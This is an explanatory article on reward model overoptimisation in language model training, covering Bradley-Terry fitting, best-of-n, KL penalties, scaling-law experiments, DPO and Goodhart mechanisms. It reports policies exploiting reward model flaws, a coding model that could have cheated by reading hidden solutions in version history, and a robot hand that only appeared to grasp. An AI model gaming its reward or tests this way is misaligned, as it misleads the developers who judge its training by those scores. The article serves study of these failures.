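# Reward model overoptimisation, and how to tell whether a policy can safely be optimised against a learned reward

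## Reward models and what it means to optimise against one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response a numerical score. It is trained so that, of two responses, the one people would prefer gets the higher score. Developers use it as a substitute for human judgment when training chatbots and other language models. Training can require millions of judgments, on qualities such as helpfulness or tone that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else.

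The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The base policy is the same model before this stage of training. The proxy reward is the reward model's score for a response, and the true reward is how good the response is by the intended standard. Developers usually cannot observe the true reward directly, so they can optimise only the proxy. The practical question is how much the true reward improves as the proxy reward increases.

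### Fitting scores to comparisons

People find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, so reward models are trained on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the person preferred that answer. The label records which answer the person preferred, but not why. The preferred answer had the correct name, included a note of caution and was longer, and a reward model fitted to this pair could learn to reward any of these features.

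Training sets hold many thousands of such pairs. InstructGPT is the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard. Its developers used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). People ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

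$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. When the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. Liu and colleagues point out that if only the last layer is trained, this is ordinary logistic regression on the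 difference between the two responses' features.

The formula uses only differences in score, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. If the score on a prompt rises by two points during training, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the new response to the old one 88% of the time. That prediction is only as good as the reward model is on responses of the new kind.

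Many recent reward models, usually called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before giving the score that the policy is trained to maximise. In the recipe for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a language model reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair.

### Two ways to push a policy towards high scores

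The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. The policy doesn't change, but every answer requires n times as much generation. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, typically with 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

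In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with better-than-average scores become more probable and the others less. The updated policy then writes the next batch. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from the base policy, but thousands of small updates can accumulate until the policy writes responses that the base policy would almost never have produced. Most of the problems with learned rewards come from these responses.

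To say how far a policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an optimised policy P and a base policy Q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Suppose the base policy answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16, about 0.37 nats. Going from 90/10 back to 50/50 would cost 0.51, so the KL divergence is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. Nobody can sum over every possible response of a language model. In practice one samples responses from the optimised policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities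 that the two policies give them.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to picture larger KL divergences. If a policy keeps only the base policy's responses that fall in some subset, its KL divergence from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability under the base policy. Ten nats therefore corresponds to restricting the policy to one in 22,000 of the base policy's responses.

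For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, so anyone who wants to optimise further uses reinforcement learning. The benefit can differ at the same divergence. OpenAI found that best-of-n gains more than reinforcement learning from the same small divergence, and a policy can reach a given divergence by becoming more accurate or by flattering the user more.

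The usual objective in reinforcement learning builds the divergence in as a penalty:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{proxy reward}] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{base policy})$$

A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to increase its score. Developers may also set an optimisation budget in advance, which is a limit on the KL divergence, n, or the number of training steps.

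### Overoptimisation, overfitting and faulty tests

Overoptimisation is the stage at which further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute it to the reward model being an imperfect proxy, and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The true reward typically rises at first, which is partly why the later decline is easy to miss.

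Overfitting is a separate fault, in which a reward model does well on the comparisons it was trained on but worse on fresh comparisons from the same source. A held-out set therefore exposes it, and developers commonly guard against it by training on the data only once. A reward model with no overfitting can still lead to overoptimisation, because the optimised policy's responses may differ from those in both the training and held-out comparisons. Lambert explains that in overoptimisation the policy really has become better at the proxy, but "the metric itself was never quite right", whereas overfitting shows up as a gap between two samples of the same task.

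Reward model overoptimisation also differs from exploiting a faulty programmed test. For coding and mathematics, developers often score responses with a program instead of a learned model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a software-engineering model on a pass-or-fail reward from hidden tests of its code. The model could have cheated by reading the correct solution in the project's version history, so the engineers deleted the later history from the test environment and blocked the commands that could fetch it again over the network. Such a hole may be hard to find, but once it is found, someone can close it and check that it is closed. A reward model's errors lie in its weights and are spread over all the responses that its training comparisons represented badly, so they can't be fixed by correcting a line of code.

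*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for the exploitation of both learned and programmed rewards, on the grounds that every scorer compresses what people care about and so gives the same score to responses of very different worth. This diagnosis seems right, but the remedies differ enough to keep the two cases separate.

Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. This is plausible if optimisation continues without limit, but a particular training run may reach the limit of its budget before overoptimisation occurs.

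### The agreement claim and the improvement claim

A developer who calls a reward model good may mean either of two things, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported the other.

- The agreement claim: on a given set of responses, the reward model agrees with people about which are better. The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score.
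- The improvement claim: a policy trained to maximise the reward model, from a named base policy, with a named optimiser, budget and set of prompts, ends up better by people's judgment and not worse.

Suppose a cooking assistant writes answers of 30 to 200 words. Within that range, people prefer the longer of two answers four times out of five, because the short ones tend to leave out the timings. A reward model that only counted words would therefore agree with people on a respectable 80% of held-out comparisons. After a few thousand updates of reinforcement learning against this reward model, the assistant answers a question about boiling an egg with 2,000 words, including irrelevant history, and people prefer its old answers. The reward model still agrees with people on 80% of the held-out comparisons, but none of those comparisons included a 2,000-word answer.

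The same word-counter would have done some good under best-of-4, which picks the longest of four ordinary answers, usually one that includes the timings. But if the base policy already writes complete answers, even best-of-4 may only add padding. Best-of-4 could also fail with the original assistant if the prompts were questions like how many grams there are in an ounce, where the shortest answer is best. The improvement claim therefore has to name the optimisation method, the base policy and the prompts, because changing any of them can make a true claim false even when the reward model stays the same.

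A similar but milder case occurred at OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses after the launch of GPT-5.1, and still more common in later models. The company traced this to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same problem without those words. One goblin in an answer is harmless, and a person comparing two answers might well have liked it, but training made the word so frequent that users and staff complained. The habit also spread beyond the prompts where the reward applied, with mentions rising by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy personality as with it. OpenAI does not say whether a learned model produced the signal, or how often the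 signal agreed with people, so the case illustrates how training magnifies a small bias in a reward but does not test the two claims.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It measures policies by a gold rating, a score that stands in for true quality. One policy, trained against a reward model that had been trained for judging, rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf model of the same size was at 542. Which reward model was better to train against therefore depended on when training stopped. In a separate experiment, the reward model with the highest accuracy on fixed comparisons did not produce the strongest policy.

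### Where developers use learned reward models in 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model built on human preferences. In 2023 it was the main part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. It is now one of several parts, used mostly for tasks where a program can't check the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model guided by written rubrics for the rest. DeepSeek's developers have dropped the older kind of reward model that outputs only a number. The policy itself does the judging, and they train it in both roles together. They report that this makes the scoring highly robust, but Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

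Several developers now train a separate specialist for each kind of skill, then train a single final model to imitate all of them. They use learned rewards mainly to train the conversation specialist. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026), that specialist learns primarily by RLHF. A generative reward model compares each of its responses with a fixed response from another company's model, and the reward is an average over several rubrics. The imitation stage doesn't use the reward model, but the final model still learns to match a specialist that was trained against it, including that specialist's faults.

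NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports that larger and more capable policies exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the policy. Generative reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a new reward model on the same large model that it was training.

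## Measuring where further optimisation starts to do harm

To find where further optimisation starts to do harm, someone has to optimise a policy by different amounts and judge each result by something other than the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They optimised several policies against one reward model, some lightly and some very heavily, then hired people to compare each policy's summaries with those the posts' authors had written.

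Light optimisation produced summaries that people preferred to the base policy's. With more optimisation, people's approval fell further below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. One policy, about 250 nats from the base policy, summarised a 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed this with a complaint about his long-term fitness, and ended with a plea for a change of policy. The policy wrote nearly the same summary, with the nouns changed, for posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent.

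Badly overoptimised summaries are easy to recognise, but the point where quality peaks is much harder to find, because the summaries there still read well and a little more optimisation makes them only slightly worse. In a 2022 post, OpenAI said that in settings such as summarisation it could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall.

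Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimise summaries for ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. As judged by people, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised for the learned reward.

Tracing such a curve with human comparisons is expensive. Suppose people prefer one policy's summaries to the reference 61% of the time and another's 59%. With 2,500 comparisons for each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 2-point gap could easily be chance. A full curve needs many such measurements, and they have to be repeated for every new reward model.

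### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human judgements by using a large reward model instead. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the true reward and measured how well smaller reward models served as proxies for it.

1. A base policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. In most runs it was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.
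2. The gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, scored both responses in each pair. The higher-scoring one counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that restrains how much each update changes the policy. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.
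5. Along the way they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the KL divergence from the base policy.

They shifted the scores so that the base policy averages zero. One unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

Best-of-n is convenient here because one batch of responses can be used for every n up to the batch size. Suppose there are four responses, ranked by proxy reward, and n is 2. Of the six possible pairs, best-of-2 selects the top response from three, the second from two, the third from one and the last from none. The expected gold reward of best-of-2 is therefore the average of the four gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. This uses the responses far more efficiently than running best-of-2 repeatedly.

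The best-of-n formula for KL divergence needs no sampling at all, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Replace each response by its percentile u, the share of the base policy's responses that score lower on the proxy. For the base policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

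$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n. At n = 1,000 this comes to 5.9 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The percentile argument assumes that each individual response has negligible probability. If a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the proxy favours "yes", best-of-n can at most answer "yes" every time. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. This is usually tiny for long free-form answers, but for short factual ones the formula can badly overstate how far the policy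 has moved.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the gold reward well. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For a small change to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

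In both, the gain from optimisation is greater when a is larger, and harm builds up faster when b is larger. The values of a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models.

For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at the peak, where d = a/2b and the score is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mislabels a/2b, the location of the maximum, as the maximum score.) Beyond the peak, more optimisation makes the policy worse, though it remains better than the base policy until d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

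For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and has height b exp(a/b − 1). The policy falls back to the base policy's level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

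| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these values, best-of-64 gets 92% of the greatest possible gain. Increasing n to 60,000 takes far more computation and loses only 7% of the gain. Best-of-n can overoptimise, but it takes so much computation that people usually stop before it does much damage.

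With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. At 20 nats the reward is down to 1.12. At 55 nats the policy is no better than the base policy, and at 100 nats it is 1.5 units worse. The location of the peak is very sensitive to b. If b were 0.4, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to 20, whereas the same proportional change for best-of-n would move its peak only from 6.25 nats to 9.8. Fitting the reinforcement learning curve to a few noisy measurements is therefore likely to give a poor estimate of where the peak is.

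Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the data, so its fit is weaker evidence. That formula also cannot be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite, although a variant without this fault extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to d while the gold reward turns down.

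Both curves are averages over many prompts, so a policy can be at its best on average when it is already well past its best on some prompts. For one prompt in the experiment, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winning response at n = 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was a muddled sentence about a tornado, whose proxy reward was much higher, at 0.90, but whose gold reward was −0.34.

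### What moves the peak

A policy could be optimised further against a larger proxy reward model before the gold reward began to fall. With the policy and the data held fixed, b fell smoothly for both methods as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of proxy, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came from harm growing more slowly with optimisation. The trend was regular enough for them to predict the peak gold reward for other proxy sizes.

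More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than collecting new ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

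In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They used up to 300,000 comparisons and values of n up to 8,192. The peak gold reward again rose with the amount of data, and they derived a law that relates the optimisation budget to the number of comparisons. The trend persisted when they used noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, to mimic the inconsistency of real labellers. But they optimised only by selecting or reweighting responses from the base policy, so they did not test the curve for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

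The effect of policy size is much less clear. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started better and gained less from optimisation, but the KL divergence at which performance peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. This surprised them, since one might expect a more capable policy to find the reward model's errors sooner.

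Later results on policy size are mixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. Against a reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion policy at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended after about 460 steps. Against a reward model that gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. NVIDIA's report that larger policies exploit reward models more often fits the first of these results. However, training steps don't measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, as KL divergence in nats does, so a larger policy that peaks at an earlier step may have moved just as far. The story-writing experiments do support using a large reward model, since the 4-billion policy got its best result with a reward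 model of 14 billion parameters.

### KL divergence as a measure and as a penalty

The KL divergence at which true reward peaks under one optimisation method is a poor guide to where it will peak under another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a policy and to make it worse. Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

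Some of the KL divergence between a policy and its starting point has nothing to do with quality. If training made a policy write "do not" instead of "don't", the divergence would rise while the reward stayed the same. The average divergence would hardly change if the policy began to give dangerous advice on one rare kind of question. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers said they had used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did.

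Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gain in gold reward, but its gold reward peaks higher. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n about the same at equal proxy reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further from the base policy.

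Developers often add a KL penalty in the hope of preventing overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping, which ends training before the harm sets in. A policy trained with the penalty settled at some KL divergence, where its gold reward was the same as that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which made the policy look better than it was. The researchers warned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings.

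Keeping a policy close to its starting point with a KL penalty can still help a great deal. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for keeping the policy's responses varied. Policies of all three sizes then quickly overoptimised at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty stayed stable. The middle size, with 2.8 billion parameters, overoptimised even when they cut the learning rate to a twentieth. They ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance. The result is compatible with the KL penalty acting as a form of early stopping, since a penalty that halts the policy before true reward peaks will look stable.

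A penalty can also stop a policy too soon. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the best gold rating. The rating peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty and at 1,122 with a penalty fifty times weaker. The team's rough estimates put the policy's movement at less than 1 nat even with the weakest penalty, so these runs may never have come near the point where a penalty helps.

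### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the base policy and lowers that of the rejected one. Because the policy has no separate reward model to exploit, one might expect DPO to avoid overoptimisation.

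*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers used each method to train policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With loose constraints, the best policy often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The decline therefore began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so repeated training on the same examples did not cause it.

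In these experiments, the smallest policies overoptimised first and the largest overoptimised least, especially under IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of continually widening it. DPO has a well-known tendency to produce long summaries, but penalising length only changed the curve and did not remove the decline.

This happens because the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and the second, which disagree. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives those two equal probability. A policy that gives each of them 50% satisfies this, but so does one that puts almost all its probability on the third response, which nobody has judged. With real language, nearly every possible response is unjudged.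 Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability onto responses outside the data.

The reinforcement learning curve from the earlier experiments fitted their win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. *RePO* (2025), which introduces a method that doesn't use the base policy as a reference, reports a good fit for the same curve with d replaced by the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses. A formula with two adjustable constants can fit many curves that rise and then fall, so the exact formula is better treated as a convenient description than as a law, although the rise and fall itself is well established across methods.

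### What a gold reward model leaves out

A proxy may misjudge which response the labels favour, or the labels may favour a response that people don't want. Experiments with a gold model measure only the first kind of error, because they treat the labels as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a robotic hand trained from human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a gold model had been trained on those human judgments, its score would have risen along with the proxy's, and the experiment would have shown no harm.

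The riddle about holes shows that a gold model can easily be wrong. The winning response at n = 30,000 was that a pothole is a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

Proxy and gold models may also share mistakes. In the 2022 experiments both were GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from the gold model's labels. Where both make the same mistake, the gold reward keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall, so the measured peak comes too late. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for policies that could, and policies in 2026 are far more capable than the ones they tested.

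The story-writing experiments in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* give a clear example of harm that a gold model failed to detect. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with the votes on such stories 79% of the time. But it also gave high ratings to a policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold model compared two stories written for the same prompt, so it could not detect repetition across prompts, which a regular reader would have noticed at once.

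The team then used a different, larger model to compare the best policies from the two kinds of reward model on 80 pairs of stories. The gold model had rated the policy from the verdict-only reward model clearly higher, but the larger model chose that policy's stories in 42 of the 80 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance.

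## How small errors in the reward become large losses

Suppose a reward model scores every response correctly except for one kind of bad response, such as one that cites a court case that doesn't exist, which it scores above almost everything else. One in 10,000 of the base policy's responses is of this kind. In a test on pairs of the base policy's responses, about one pair in 5,000 includes a bad one, so the flaw lowers ranking accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. More than a third of test sets of 5,000 pairs would contain no such pair.

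Best-of-n picks a bad response whenever at least one of the n responses is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. To see how this affects quality, suppose each bad response has a true reward of −5 and a score of 5, and the true rewards of the other responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| n | Chance of picking a bad response | Average true reward |
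|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 3.9% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.7 |

True reward peaks at about n = 400 and then falls. Even at the peak, someone who read ten of the chosen responses would have a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning could go further, since a policy that writes only bad responses is just 9.2 nats from the base policy.

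### A ceiling on the error

A short calculation limits how much harm any reward model's errors can do. Let the error e be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let Q be the base policy and P the optimised one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[e] = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\frac{P}{Q}\,e\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^2]} = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[e^2]}$$

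The average error under the optimised policy P equals the average, under the base policy Q, of the error multiplied by P/Q. A response that optimisation has made five times as likely therefore counts five times. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root-mean-square error under Q multiplied by the root-mean-square value of P/Q. The second factor equals √(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (P/Q)² under Q, minus 1, so it depends only on how the policy has changed.

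*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound with the reward model's training data in place of the base policy's responses, and calls the factor an amplification. It also shows that this factor is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the prompts in the training comparisons but 20% of the prompts from users. The factor for prompts is then 2.2, even if the policy has not changed.

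For best-of-n, the density of the winning response's percentile u is n uⁿ⁻¹. The square of the factor by which the base policy's root-mean-square error is multiplied to bound the average error is the integral of n²u²ⁿ⁻² from 0 to 1, which is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 under the base policy, the average error under best-of-n can therefore be up to 0.29 at n = 16 and 2.2 at n = 1,000.

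These figures are ceilings, not forecasts. An error reaches the ceiling only if it is largest on exactly the responses that optimisation makes more likely, in proportion to how much more likely they become. The flaw in the opening example is an error of 10 on one response in 10,000, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.1. A reward model could have the same root-mean-square error because every score is slightly off, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average error in the responses that best-of-n picks would be:

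| n | Small errors everywhere | Rare large errors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

At n = 16, the reward model with small errors everywhere and the one with rare errors are equally safe, but by n = 1,000 the one with rare errors does about thirty times as much harm. It does so even though it ranks pairs more accurately, reversing at most 0.02% of them, compared with about 3% for the other model.

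A limit on the largest error would be far more useful than a limit on the average. If the reward model were never wrong by more than 0.1 on any response, the policy with the highest proxy reward would lose at most 0.2 in true reward compared with the best policy available (its regret). This is because the proxy could underrate the best policy by at most 0.1 and overrate the chosen one by at most 0.1. But nobody can check every response a language model might write to confirm that such a limit holds.

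Limiting the KL divergence does not limit the amplification factor. The factor is always at least the exponential of half the KL divergence, so at 10 nats it is at least 148, but it can be enormous even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the base policy gives some response a probability of one in a trillion, and the optimised policy gives it 1% while otherwise behaving as before. The KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, but the amplification factor is 10,000. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) therefore uses the chi-squared divergence to express how a reward model's accuracy under the base policy carries over to other policies.

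### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The bound limits the damage but doesn't show what causes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional effect occurs whenever a proxy contains noise. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest-scoring responses are usually a bit of both. Let X be the true reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of a response is then its proxy reward multiplied by

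$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the expected true reward rises by 1/1.25, or 0.8, for each extra point of score. A response that scores 3 points above average is therefore only 2.4 points better than average in expectation. This is disappointing but not harmful, because the response with the highest score is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it.

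If this were the only effect, true reward would always rise with proxy reward. Because their gold reward fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors were not of this well-behaved kind or another mechanism contributed.

The extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches responses unlike those where the proxy worked. The reward model may have learned a relationship that is too simple, or the relationship may change outside the familiar range. Suppose the true value of a cooking answer with L words is L − L²/800. This is nearly a straight line between 30 and 200 words, so a reward model that fits a straight line to answers in that range has a correlation of 0.997 with the true value there. But the true value peaks at 400 words and returns to zero at 800. The fitted line predicts about +1,440 for a 2,000-word answer, whose true value is −3,000.

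The causal effect occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not produce it. For the word-counting reward model described earlier, that feature is length. Best-of-n still tends to find an informative answer, but a policy trained to write longer answers may add only padding. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for such interventions, so by their definition best-of-n cannot cause the effect, because it only selects among answers.

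The adversarial effect requires an agent that exploits the proxy for its own goals. One example is the story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. The counterpart in training would be a policy that understood the reward model's weaknesses and deliberately wrote to exploit them. A policy can also learn to exploit a weakness by trial and error, without understanding it, so exploitation is not by itself evidence of this effect.

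Gao and colleagues expected the extremal effect to cause most of the fall in gold reward, and thought that larger reward models did better because they stayed more accurate on unfamiliar responses. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't separate the mechanisms. In the opening example, a few very large errors are enough to make true reward fall, even though every response comes from the base policy and none is of a new kind.

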